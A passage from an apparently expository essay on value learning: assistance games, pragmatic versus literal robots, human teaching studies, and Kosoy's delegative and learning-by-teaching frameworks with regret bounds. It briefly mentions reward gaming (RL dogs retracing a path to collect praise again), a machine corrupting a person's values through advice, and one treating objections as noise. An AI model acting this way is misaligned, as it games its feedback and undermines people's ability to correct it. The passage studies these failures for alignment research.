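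A person and an assistant might be able to learn a convention through practice. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a game repeated over T rounds. In each round, the person acts, and the assistant sees the action and responds. The person's preference may change between rounds. They found efficient algorithms for both players that, in the long run, earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The total shortfall from that 63% grows roughly like T^(3/4), or like √T if the players agree on a code beforehand. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, they also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage.

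In this method, the person changes convention rarely and the assistant adapts quickly. That division seems reasonable, but the person still has to follow a prescribed algorithm that plans for both of them. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, whereas most value learning problems are hard because the assistant has no such signal.

### Replacing the agreement with a model of teaching

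Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look to psychology for a substitute. People are not ideally rational, but they are good at working out what others believe, and they naturally choose examples that will help a learner. Fisac and colleagues therefore model a pedagogic demonstrator as follows:

P(a_H | θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)).

Here a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the robot. The formula adds b, the robot's current belief about θ, to Boltzmann rationality, so an action is good partly because of what the robot will learn from it. The robot uses this formula as its human model when it updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Researchers call such a robot pragmatic, by analogy with a listener working out what a speaker means, whereas a literal robot assumes that the person is only pursuing the goal.

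The value of a person's action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on when people take that action. Fisac and colleagues therefore work backwards from the end of the task, looking for a way of acting and a way of interpreting actions that are consistent with each other.

In one test of the method, set in a simulated kitchen, a person wants soup but the robot thinks they want salad. The two recipes have the same ingredients, except that the salad also has spinach. The person takes the same actions whether the robot is literal or pragmatic, and on the second turn they wait. The literal robot does not infer the right recipe from the wait, but the pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach by now, and it switches to soup.

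With four recipes, the team cooked the intended meal this often:

| How reliable the person is | Literal robot, person ignores what it infers | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These gains are large, but the simulated people taught exactly as the pragmatic robot expected. The table therefore shows how much a convention helps when people and robot share it, and gives no evidence about whether real people follow this one.

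*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) explains why a literal robot can get stuck. A person and a robot are building a shape and have stacked two blocks. Each will now add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot starts 20% confident that the person wants the wide shape.

Someone who wants the wide shape has to put their block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape and ignores the robot might put it in either place, since the robot can add the other. When a literal robot sees a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape rises to

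0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = 33%.

The robot's belief in the wide shape is still below half, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side, which also makes the tall shape. So a person who wants the wide shape can't get it. Lazarski and Fisac proved that this happens whenever the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is below one third, even if the robot assumes that the person is perfectly rational.

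A pragmatic robot avoids this problem. A pedagogic person who wanted the tall shape would put their block on top, because that leaves no doubt. So when the person puts a block at the side, the robot becomes 100% certain that they want the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac show that one round of such reasoning solves the whole game if every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the person's reward. The result doesn't apply to the office-supplies game, where signalling does reduce the person's reward.

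### How people actually teach

People change their behaviour when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) ran two experiments comparing people performing a task with people demonstrating it to a learner. The demonstrators' behaviour changed as a Bayesian model of teaching predicted. In a grid with coloured tiles, they were more likely to walk over several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles repeatedly, which would be pointless for someone who only wanted to reach the goal. Standard IRL algorithms learned more from these demonstrations, even though the algorithms did not account for teaching. In a related paper on communicative demonstration, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetition and exaggeration carry meaning because both sides understand that the actor is trying to convey something.

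It is less clear that people teach in the way a given algorithm needs. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to train Sophie, a character in a video game, to bake a cake. Participants could not tell Sophie what to do. They could only send a reward between −1 and 1, either in general or attached to an object, and the instructions described these rewards as feedback. Sophie ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that treated every reward as a verdict on what had just happened. All but one participant succeeded in teaching the task, but they used the rewards in ways the algorithm could not interpret:

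- Many tried to give directions. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up. For eight people, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the last object Sophie had used.
- They were encouraging. On average 69.8% of rewards were positive, and most people leaned this way even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing well.
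- They adjusted to the learner. Participants gave more rewards per action as training went on, and several explained that they had realised their feedback was helping. Many also stopped attaching rewards to objects once they noticed that this made no difference.

The last finding supports the view that people teach with a particular learner in mind. However, they had to work out what the learner was like by trial and error, and their adjustments did not always help. Sophie's algorithm would have benefited more from early rewards than from late ones.

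As an explanation, *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues that people use praise and criticism to communicate how good an action is, and don't intend them as rewards for the learner to collect. If a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys, he hopes she will understand that sharing is good and keep sharing when he is out of the room. A learner that only wanted praise would stop sharing when the praise stopped.

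In one experiment, people trained a virtual dog to follow a path to a goal while avoiding certain areas. Almost everyone rewarded the dog for steps along the path as well as for reaching the goal. Some of the dogs ran standard reinforcement learning algorithms and learned to walk back along the path to collect the same rewards again, but people kept rewarding them. Knox and colleagues warned of the same loop when engineers mistake an advantage function for a reward function. A machine that treats praise as information about the value of an action has no incentive to retrace the path for more praise.

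### Which wrong assumption costs more?

If some people teach and others just do the task, the robot may have the wrong model of the person. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to mistake a literal person for a teacher or a teacher for a literal person. In their opening example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether they may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal demonstrator uses either surface equally often, while a pedagogic demonstrator always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot then sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is just doing the task, lowers its belief that grass is allowed from 50% to one third. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, rules it out completely, which is a serious error if the person wasn't trying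 to teach.

Milli and Dragan proved a general ranking of the four possible pairs. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ the literal and pragmatic robot, and U the payoff that a pair shares. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The pragmatic robot, R₁, is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so replacing it with the literal robot, R₀, cannot help. A pedagogic person, also by definition, does at least as well with R₀ as a literal person does. And R₀ is the best partner for a literal person, so replacing it with R₁ cannot help. Therefore a pedagogic person with a literal robot always does at least as well as a literal person with a pragmatic robot. This ranking compares payoffs, not how much each mistake loses relative to the right assumption. Taking a pedagogic person literally can lose more, because that person might have done very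 well with a pragmatic robot.

The block game shows what this looks like in numbers. If 20% of people want the wide shape, the pairs build the right shape this often:

| | Person teaches | Person ignores the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

Each mistake loses 20 percentage points here, so the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than half of people teach. The theorem ranks the outcomes but doesn't give the size of the differences between them, so the break-even point will be different in other games. It also assumes that a literal robot does at least as well with people who teach as with people who don't. Sophie's trainers may not have met that condition when they rewarded empty bowls.

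Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on data from 60 people in one of the *Showing versus Doing* experiments. Participants walked through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. In the literal condition, participants earned two cents for each point they scored. In the teaching condition, participants were also told that a learner would watch their demonstration and then act in a different grid, and that the learner's points would be added to their own bonus. Both robots tried to guess which of the eight reward functions was true.

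As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, although this difference was not statistically significant. In simulations, where the people followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better.

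One possible reason is that not everyone who is asked to teach does so. The pedagogic model fit better for only 70% of people in the teaching condition, whereas the literal model fit better for 89.7% of people in the other condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. They also modelled people who switch between literal and pedagogic actions. The pragmatic robot was 97% accurate if everyone switched half the time, and 90% accurate if each simulated person switched as often as a real participant seemed to.

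This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one. People must also have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways, which nobody has identified and which the literal robot handled better. Giving the pragmatic robot the mixed model did not change its accuracy, even though that model predicted people's behaviour far better.

Steinhardt and Evans worried that the model that predicts best may be wrong about values, and Milli and Dragan give a small numerical example, adapted here to a kitchen. Suppose a person wants soup or salad and does one of three things. People purée tomatoes only for soup, chop spinach only for salad, and slice bread for either. In nine observations, three people wanted soup, of whom two puréed tomatoes and one sliced bread, and six wanted salad, of whom four chopped spinach and two sliced bread.

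| Model | Chance of slicing bread if soup | Chance of slicing bread if salad | Probability of all nine actions, relative to model B | Probability given to the nine true goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4 | 0.125 |
| B | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.148 |

Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly. Model B gets spinach wrong, but this doesn't affect inference, since spinach always means salad. Only bread is ambiguous, and model B treats salad as the more likely goal, which is right two times out of three. Model B does better only because both models start from even odds when salad was twice as common, and model B's error happens to cancel that out. With the right starting odds, model A would infer the goals as well as model B. So a more accurate model of the human can make inference worse when another of the machine's assumptions is wrong, and in practice one probably is most of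 the time.

Milli and Dragan conclude that it may be better to build simple robots that people find easy to teach than robots that rely on people teaching in a particular way. Lazarski and Fisac disagree, arguing that a pragmatic robot gives people more control because it responds more strongly to what they do, even if its model of them is inaccurate. The block game supports both sides. A literal robot does better with people who are not thinking about it, but someone who wants the wide shape can get it only from a pragmatic robot, and only if they know the convention. Average performance probably matters more for a robot that strangers use once, but the ability to correct the robot seems more important if it has a regular user or could do real damage by not responding to correction.

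### A teacher who does not know the answer

All these models assume that the person knows θ. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Learning known information when the information is not* that this is false, and that the error can be disastrous. He thinks that people have partial models of the world, with clear preferences inside each one, and that a person's true reward function has to be constructed from these. In his view, people's stated preferences are simplifications that hold in familiar situations.

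Armstrong imagines a machine that asks someone what they really want. The person says money, and confirms it when asked whether they are sure. If the machine assumes that the person knows their own reward function, it starts maximising money. If it assumes that the answer is a simplification, it keeps asking questions, such as whether the person would still want the money if they couldn't buy anything with it and everyone despised them.

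Pragmatic interpretation makes this problem worse. A pragmatic robot assumes that a good teacher who also cared about friendship would have mentioned it, so it treats the omission as evidence that the person doesn't care about friendship. That inference is sound only if the person had the full list in mind.

Defenders of CIRL could point out that Armstrong accepts that the assumption is harmless in many applications, and a person who wants soup, for example, usually does know it. They could also say that CIRL gives people more chances to object than passive observation does, so someone who sees the machine pursuing money too far can tell it to stop. This helps with mistakes that people notice in time, but not if the machine has already classified the objection as noise.

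A more ambitious reply is to model the person as learning too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this for someone who discovers their tastes by trying things out. But their model still has a fixed reward function for the person to discover, and Armstrong argues that there may not be one until somebody constructs it.

Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014), in *A social learning formalism for learners*, had already proposed a framework that allows for teachers who are wrong, confused or missing information. It defines success by what the teacher would want if the teacher understood everything he or she considers relevant. Suppose a robot cleans a flat and its owner is delighted, but the noise disturbed the neighbours. If the owner would have objected on learning this, the robot did badly by this definition, even if the owner praised it.

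In this framework, demonstrations, button presses, remarks and glances are all evidence, and the machine has to learn what each one means. A teacher who presses a "good" button might be comparing the latest action with the best possible one, or only with the last few attempts. Once the machine has learned a task from clearer evidence, it can infer which comparison the teacher was making from when they pressed the button.

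The drawback, which Cederborg and Oudeyer acknowledge, is that with a real teacher in an ordinary environment, an experimenter has no numerical measure of the learner's success, and the task is no longer a well-defined inference problem. The learner must also predict what the teacher would think if better informed, and the teacher's behaviour gives only indirect evidence of that.

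## Learning from a trusted advisor, and the limits of what a person can demonstrate

Kosoy's delegation approach addresses two problems together, misreading what people want and making mistakes that can't be undone. A robot that makes soup when its owner wanted salad can do better the next day, but a machine that sets a boiler's pressure too high may not get another chance, however well it interprets people. Under delegation, the machine can hand any decision to a trusted person, the advisor, and it learns from what the advisor does.

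Most of the research described so far starts with a model of the person and an algorithm, and then tests them. Kosoy starts with a guarantee that would make a machine safe and looks for an algorithm that provably meets it, which *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* calls a "desiderata-first approach". The guarantee is a regret bound, which limits how much regret the machine can build up. Each proof depends on explicit assumptions about the advisor, so readers can judge whether a real person would meet them.

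### Mistakes that a machine cannot undo

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the problem with two actions. In one world, action a earns 1 point per round, and action b leads to a trap, a state that earns nothing and that the machine can never leave. In another world, the two actions are swapped. A machine that doesn't know which world it is in can only guess. Whatever probability it gives each action, in one of the two worlds it has at least an even chance of falling into the trap, and so loses at least half of the available reward on average.

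Theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning usually get around this by assuming that there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and ignoring damage from earlier episodes when scoring later ones. Kosoy points out that algorithms with the second type of guarantee tend to explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is acceptable in a video game, but not in surgery or on a spaceship, unless engineers can first train the machine in a faithful simulation.

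Extreme caution doesn't work either. A machine that thinks lifting its left arm might be disastrous will never lift it, so it will never learn whether lifting it is safe. Kosoy calls this Bayesian paranoia. The machine needs knowledge that it cannot safely get by experiment. People often have this knowledge but find it hard to write down, and an advisor can pass it on by acting.

### When only the advisor knows the reward

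Kosoy first developed the idea in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In this setting, DIRL for short, the advisor knows both the environment and the reward function, and the machine knows neither. Each round has four steps:

1. The machine estimates how much value it would lose, on average, by taking each action.
2. If the expected loss of some action is small enough, the machine takes that action.
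3. Otherwise, it delegates. The advisor picks an action, which has the same effect as if the machine had taken it.
4. The machine observes what happened, including the advisor's choice if it delegated, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

The machine never sees the reward, so everything it learns about values comes from the advisor's choices. Write L(a) for the total reward that action a loses compared with the best action. The assumption about the advisor is that, for every action,

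P(a) ≤ exp(−β L(a)) × P(the advisor's most likely action).

It follows that the most likely action is optimal. If it had a positive loss, its probability would have to be smaller than itself. A Boltzmann-rational advisor satisfies the assumption, but so does anyone who makes costly mistakes even less often than the Boltzmann formula predicts. Let t be the horizon, roughly the number of rounds that matter before discounting makes rewards negligible. The proof allows β to shrink as t grows, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/t^(1/3). (Kosoy measures value as a share of the total, so in the original notation β has to grow faster than t^(2/3).)

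Kosoy gives an example with three actions: the best earns 1 point, the second earns nothing that round, and the third is a trap. The machine starts with six equally likely hypotheses about which action is which. With β = 1, an advisor who follows the Boltzmann formula takes the best action 73% of the time and the second 27% of the time. The trap would lose about 1,000 points over a horizon of 1,000 rounds, so the advisor takes it with a probability of about 1 in 10^434.

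In Kosoy's proof, the machine acts on its own when it expects to lose less than 1/(β t^(1/3)) points, which is 0.1 here. At first, any action has a one in three chance of being the trap, so the expected loss is over 300 points and the machine delegates. The advisor's first choice is almost certainly not the trap. After that, the machine only has to work out which of the two harmless actions is better. Each time the advisor picks one of them, the odds that it is the better one rise by a factor of e ≈ 2.7. When one action is three choices ahead, the odds in its favour are 20 to 1, the expected loss is 0.05 points, and the machine stops delegating. (The proof also drops hypotheses that become very improbable, which this calculation ignores.)

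| Horizon | Lead the machine waits for | Average number of delegations | Average share of reward lost | Share lost if the advisor always acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rounds | 3 choices | 6 | 4.9% | 27% |
| 1,000,000 rounds | 5 choices | 11 | 0.7% | 27% |

The machine loses much less than the advisor would, and the share it loses shrinks as the horizon grows. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the small chance that the advisor's early choices were misleading. When they are, the machine settles on the useless action and never detects the mistake, because it doesn't see the reward.

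For the general case, the explicit bound in *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* implies that total regret over the horizon grows like t^(2/3)/β. The argument has three parts:

- The machine delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about which actions are good. They must then also disagree about what the advisor is likely to do, so watching the advisor is informative. The machine can learn only a limited amount before it knows the answer, which limits the number of delegations to about t^(2/3).
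- The advisor loses little on each of those rounds. A mistake that costs L has a probability of at most exp(−βL), and L × exp(−βL) is never more than 1/(eβ). Delegated rounds therefore lose about t^(2/3)/β in total.
- On the other rounds, the machine expects to lose less than 1/(β t^(1/3)) each time. Over t rounds, this also adds up to t^(2/3)/β.

This also explains the exponent. A stricter threshold would reduce the machine's losses from acting alone but make it delegate more often, and the cube root makes the losses from acting alone and from delegating grow at the same rate.

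One reader of the 2017 essay objected that an advisor who makes random mistakes will sometimes fall into a trap, and that any fixed chance of this means losing a fixed share of the reward. Kosoy replied that the chance isn't fixed, because the advisor and the machine both become more careful as the horizon grows. That answers the mathematical objection, but the theorem then assumes an advisor who almost never makes a fatal mistake. A real person who takes a useless action 27% of the time is unlikely to make a fatal mistake only once in 10^434 decisions.

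Kosoy calls the assumption unrealistically strong. One difficulty is that no real advisor knows the whole environment. The advisor still needs some of this knowledge, because no machine can guarantee good results if the same action is fatal in one possible world and necessary in another, and nothing distinguishes the two beforehand. Kosoy therefore proves a second version for an advisor who has only beliefs about the environment. If the machine correctly assumes that these beliefs are calibrated, meaning that things the advisor considers 70% likely are true 70% of the time, its results approach the best possible as judged by those beliefs.

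The advisor also has to know the reward function already. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a film viewer who is still finding out which genres they like. Early on, this viewer would not meet the condition, because their most frequent choice might be a mistake.

### When the machine sees the reward too

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, asks much less of the advisor but lets the machine see the reward. This is delegative reinforcement learning (DRL). The advisor has to meet two conditions in every state:

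- They never take an action that destroys long-term value.
- They take a best long-term action with a probability of more than some small number ε.

Kosoy calls such an advisor ε-sane. The best action no longer has to be the one the advisor is most likely to take. In a world without traps, even an advisor who acts at random is ε-sane if ε is small enough.

The machine again has a list of hypotheses, each describing how the world responds to actions and how the advisor would behave in it. The machine divides time into intervals and, at the start of each, picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs. During the interval it follows the best policy for that hypothesis, but it checks each action first. If the advisor has some chance of taking the action under every remaining hypothesis, the machine treats the action as safe and takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.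 The machine updates its beliefs after every round and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

A small example shows when the machine delegates to its advisor, a caretaker. A boiler has three settings and may be either strong or weak. The machine assigns each hypothesis a probability of 50% and discards any hypothesis whose probability is below 5%.

| | Low | Medium | High |
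|---|---|---|---|
| Points per round while the boiler works | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| How often the caretaker picks it if the boiler is strong | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| How often the caretaker picks it if the boiler is weak | 50% | 50% | never, because it would destroy the boiler |

When the machine picks the hypothesis that the boiler is weak, it would choose medium. The caretaker might choose medium whether the boiler is weak or strong, so the machine sets it without delegating, even if it has never seen the caretaker choose medium. When the machine picks the hypothesis that the boiler is strong, it would choose high. A caretaker with a weak boiler would never choose high, so the machine delegates to the caretaker.

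If the caretaker ever picks high, the boiler must be strong, so the machine uses high from then on and earns 1 point per round, while the caretaker alone would average 0.46. If the boiler is weak, the caretaker never picks high, and each delegated round multiplies the odds of a strong boiler by 0.9. After 28 delegations the odds fall below the threshold, and the machine uses medium from then on. If the boiler is strong, there is a 5% chance that the caretaker doesn't pick high in 28 delegations. The machine then uses medium and earns 0.4 points less per round than it would with high, but the boiler survives.

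Total regret in DRL grows like t^(3/4). Over a million rounds, and ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 points, compared with 10,000 for t^(2/3). The regret comes from four sources, which depend on the threshold η and the length T of an interval:

| Source of loss | Share of the total reward lost, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| Discarding the true hypothesis | η |
| Being in a worse position at the end of an interval | 1/T |
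| Following a wrong hypothesis | √(T/(tη)) |
| Delegating | T/(tη²) |

Longer intervals reduce the second loss and a lower threshold reduces the first, but both changes increase the third and fourth. Setting η to t^(−1/4) and T to t^(1/4) makes all four shares equal to t^(−1/4), or t^(3/4) points in total.

Dividing an already small ε by 16, which means a less reliable advisor, only doubles the bound on regret. Doubling the number of hypotheses almost triples the bound, which is a serious limitation for a machine that has to consider a great many possible worlds.

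| | DIRL | DRL |
|---|---|---|
| The machine sees the reward | No | Yes |
| What the advisor must do | Take an optimal action more often than any worse action, and make costly mistakes exponentially less often | Avoid traps, and take a best action with a probability of more than ε |
| Environments covered | Very general | MDPs with finitely many states |
| Growth of total regret | t^(2/3) | t^(3/4) |
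| Growth of delegations | t^(2/3) | t^(1/4) |

DRL doesn't learn values from the advisor. It learns from the advisor which actions are safe and from the reward which actions are good, so someone still has to supply a correct reward, which is the task that value learning is meant to avoid. For value learning, this difference from DIRL matters more than the slower growth of DIRL's regret, which is a minor advantage.

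DRL is also still too demanding for real people. Kosoy notes that it assumes an advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe, so it can't be used for what Kosoy cares about most, preventing catastrophes that people can't prevent alone. A later variant covers some of these cases, according to *New paper* (2019), a summary of Kosoy's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk.

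The advisor must also be ready to take over at any moment, which is unrealistic if the machine acts many times a second. Treating a block of actions as one decision makes matters worse, because an advisor who takes the best action one time in ten gets all five actions in a block right only once in 100,000 attempts.

### People can show only what they can achieve

DIRL learns values from behaviour, but a limit that applies to all demonstrations is hard to see because of its strong assumption. In Kosoy's example, a person declines a bet on a chess game against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. They would win $100 if they won the game and lose $100 if they lost it.

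A machine that could beat Kasparov has to decide whether to take the bet on the person's behalf. The person may want the money but expect to lose, may not want more money, or may think there is something bad about playing chess. If their chance of winning is 1%, the bet is worth −$98 to them on average, so they decline. As with the cake-eater who always gives in to temptation, their behaviour is the same under every hypothesis, so the machine learns nothing from it. But if the machine has a 99% chance of winning, whether it should play depends on the person's reason for declining.

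The person's other behaviour can help in this case. If they bet on card games and play chess with friends, they probably like both money and chess. This works because the person can also pursue money and chess in ways they can manage. It doesn't work for outcomes the person has no way to achieve, since none of their choices depend on how much they value those outcomes.

Kosoy compares this with the distinction between P and NP in computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve reasonably fast, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check reasonably fast. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P. For example, checking that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes a minute on paper, but finding those two factors takes longer, and the gap becomes enormous for numbers with hundreds of digits. Similarly, achieving what you value is much harder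 than judging whether someone else has achieved it, so demonstration requires more of people than entering a score by hand, which only requires them to check the solution.

That is an advantage of scores, but Kosoy also sees drawbacks. A person would have to score everything they care about, including things far away, and a machine working towards a distant goal might get no useful score until it reached that goal.

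The same limit rules out a guarantee that the machine will do much better than the person. Suppose only the machine can bring about some outcome, which is worth G points more than the alternative under one reward function and G points less under another. The two functions agree about everything the person can do, so the person behaves identically under both. If the machine brings about the outcome with probability p, its expected regret is (1 − p)G under the first function and pG under the second. One of these is at least G/2, however long the machine watches the person. G can be larger when the machine can do more things that the person can't.

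DIRL has a regret bound only because its assumption excludes this situation. If the advisor's most likely action is always optimal, someone who consistently took their own most likely action would already be doing as well as possible. The machine can remove the advisor's random mistakes, as it did in the three-action example, but it can't find a strategy that the advisor wouldn't usually choose. An advisor could teach a machine to beat Kasparov this way only if their most likely move were the best one in every position.

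DRL can outperform its advisor. An advisor who finds the best move one time in ten would play 40 best moves in a row only once in 10^40 games. A DRL machine could learn to do it every time, because it observes who wins. But most of what people value has no such clear result. In Kosoy's later proposal, learning by teaching, the machine's advice helps the person achieve more and therefore demonstrate more.

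### Can an advisor judge a plan they do not understand?

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, questioned whether a suitable advisor could exist even for DRL. The advisor would need to understand much about how the machine makes decisions, including its model of the world, to avoid catastrophic actions and sometimes take the best one. She asked whether Kosoy expected the machine's reasoning to be highly transparent or had some other process in mind.

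Kosoy agreed that the problem was real and described it in terms of hidden reasoning. An agent's actions depend on its thoughts as well as its observations. People may act sensibly when they carry out their own plans, but when they take over halfway through a machine's plan, they don't know what the next step was supposed to be. This would be true even if the machine had behaved exactly as the advisor would have. In principle, someone could infer the missing reasoning from the record of past actions, but in practice this would take far too much computation.

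As a solution, Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep as complete a written diary of their reasoning as possible, and that the machine keep one too. The diary would count as part of the environment, so writing in it would be an action like any other. The machine would start out knowing how the diary works and assuming that its entries have no side effects on the rest of the world. Whoever took over could then read the reasons for the earlier steps.

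Taylor replied that this solved only part of the problem, because the machine's actions also change the world the advisor has to act in. If the machine is partway through building a nuclear reactor and the advisor doesn't understand reactors, the advisor can't be trusted to take a sensible next step. The machine could write its plan in the diary first, but she saw that as essentially the same as transparency.

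Kosoy accepted the description but argued that designers would not need a separate technique to produce the behavior described. A sensible advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of how it works. The machine avoids actions the advisor would never take, so it wouldn't build a reactor without that explanation either.

This is a good reason to expect the machine to stop before it does something unexplained, but it is less convincing as a way to get the reactor built. If writing in the diary is an action, the machine can write only what the advisor might have written, and someone who doesn't understand reactors would almost never write a correct explanation of one. The diary therefore works best for plans that the advisor could have worked out with enough time. For more advanced plans, the advisor has to learn from the machine first, and the theorems don't cover an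 advisor whose behaviour changes in that way. Kosoy has said that the diary idea needs a formal analysis in which the advisor is also a learning agent.

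## Learning by teaching: the machine advises and watches the response

Under delegation, the machine learns from an advisor who learns nothing from it, so it sees only what the advisor can already do. In learning by teaching (LBT), which Kosoy proposed in 2018, the person also learns from the machine, and nobody enters a score. If the machine's advice permanently changes what the person does, the machine infers that the advice was useful, and so learns something about what the person wants.

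A person might decline the bet against Kasparov for several reasons, and the machine can narrow them down by offering to supply the moves. Suppose the person believes those moves will win. Someone who only feared losing will then take the bet, while someone who dislikes chess or doesn't want the money will still decline.

### Two human roles and three modes

Learning by teaching involves two people. The advisor talks, and the operator listens and acts on the world. At any moment, the machine can choose among three modes: replacing the advisor, replacing the operator, or replacing neither. In every mode, the machine and both people see what happens next.

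| Mode | Who advises | Who acts | What the machine can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Advisor | Operator | What advice people give, what their words mean, and which actions they take |
| II | Machine | Operator | Which advice changes the operator's behaviour, and so what the operator values |
| III | Nobody needs to | Machine | How the world responds, but little about values, because no person is choosing |

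Suppose the operator is a gardener growing tomatoes and the advisor is an experienced neighbour. In mode I, the neighbour talks, the gardener waters and prunes, and the machine observes both. It doesn't know at first what the neighbour's words mean, so it has to work this out from what the gardener does after hearing them. In mode II, the machine suggests a practice, such as pinching out the side shoots, and checks whether the gardener is still doing it a month later. In mode III, the machine looks after the plants itself.

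Modes II and III are both risky. The machine could do irreversible damage when it acts, and its advice could corrupt the gardener, so that their behaviour no longer reflects their original values. Kosoy uses the safeguard from delegative reinforcement learning. The machine learns from the advisor which advice is safe to give and from the operator which actions are safe to take, and it avoids advice that no human advisor would give.

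### Recognising an answer you could not find

Kosoy illustrates the idea with graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding how two networks match. In a small case, the first network has five nodes, A to E, and the links A–B, A–C, B–C, A–D and B–E. The second has nodes 1 to 5 and the links 1–3, 1–4, 1–5, 2–4 and 4–5. The task is to pair each letter with a number so that every link in the first network corresponds to a link in the second.

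There are 120 possible pairings, and two of them work. A patient person could find one in a few minutes. With 30 nodes in each network, the number of pairings has 33 digits, which is far too many to try one by one, but you can still check a proposed pairing just by going through the list of links.

Now suppose the machine sees someone struggle with the two networks and give up. It can't tell what they were trying to do, but it has three guesses:

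- Match: every link should fall on a link.
- Count: each node's partner should have the same number of links.
- Avoid: every link should fall on a gap, meaning two nodes with no link between them.

The machine solves all three problems and proposes the answers.

| Proposed pairing | Links that fall on links | If the task is "match" | If the task is "count" | If the task is "avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
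| A4, B1, C5, D3, E2 | 3 of 5 | Person rejects | Person accepts | Person rejects |
| A4, B1, C5, D2, E3 | 5 of 5 | Person accepts | Person accepts | Person rejects |
| A2, B3, C5, D1, E4 | 0 of 5 | Person rejects | Person rejects | Person accepts |

If the person rejects the pairing in the top row and accepts the one below it, the task must be "match". The machine can then do the task alone, including for networks the person could never have handled.

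This inference still depends on how reliably people judge what they see. If the person judges each proposal correctly 90% of the time, the same two responses make "match" only 82% likely, and the machine needs to ask more. If the person accepts half of all proposals regardless of their content, the responses give the machine no information.

The example also shows a tension in the safeguard, because advice has to be something the advisor might say and yet better than what the advisor usually says. This is no problem for the five-node networks, where a person guessing at random would propose a correct pairing one time in 60 and the machine can propose one every time. For 30-node networks with only one correct pairing, a random guess would be right less than once in 10^32 attempts. A human could give the correct advice in the sense that anyone can read out a list of 30 pairs, but the odds are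 so low that no human ever would. Kosoy limits the machine to advice that a human could give "in some sense" but does not define that sense.

### What LBT assumes about people

Let V(a) be the reward that the operator can expect, by their own values, after receiving advice a. Let V* be the most reward that anyone could get for them. Ordinary IRL assumes that

V(no advice) ≈ V*,

while LBT assumes that

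V(best possible advice) ≈ V*.

If silence counts as a form of advice, anyone who meets the IRL assumption also meets the LBT assumption, since the best advice is at least as good as none. The reverse is false, because the person with the 30-node networks fails alone but succeeds with help. LBT therefore requires less skill from the person. Kosoy adds that the well-advised person probably doesn't have to be optimal in any absolute sense, because the guarantee could be that the machine does as well as that person would.

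This assumption is still a model of the human, because it describes how someone's values lead to behaviour once they have good advice. But it doesn't cover bad advice. An operator who follows every suggestion would meet the assumption perfectly, since optimal advice would make them act optimally whatever they value. Yet they would eat cake or fruit depending on which the machine suggested, so their behaviour would reveal nothing about which they prefer. For LBT to work, people also have to turn down bad advice reasonably often.

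Kosoy looks for a permanent change in behavior because people try things out of curiosity or politeness. Someone who has seen what the advice does and keeps following it without a reminder probably likes the results. This inference requires that the person can tell good results from bad ones and that the advice hasn't changed the standard by which they judge, since someone the machine has corrupted will also change their behavior permanently.

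### Is taking advice a sign that the advice was good?

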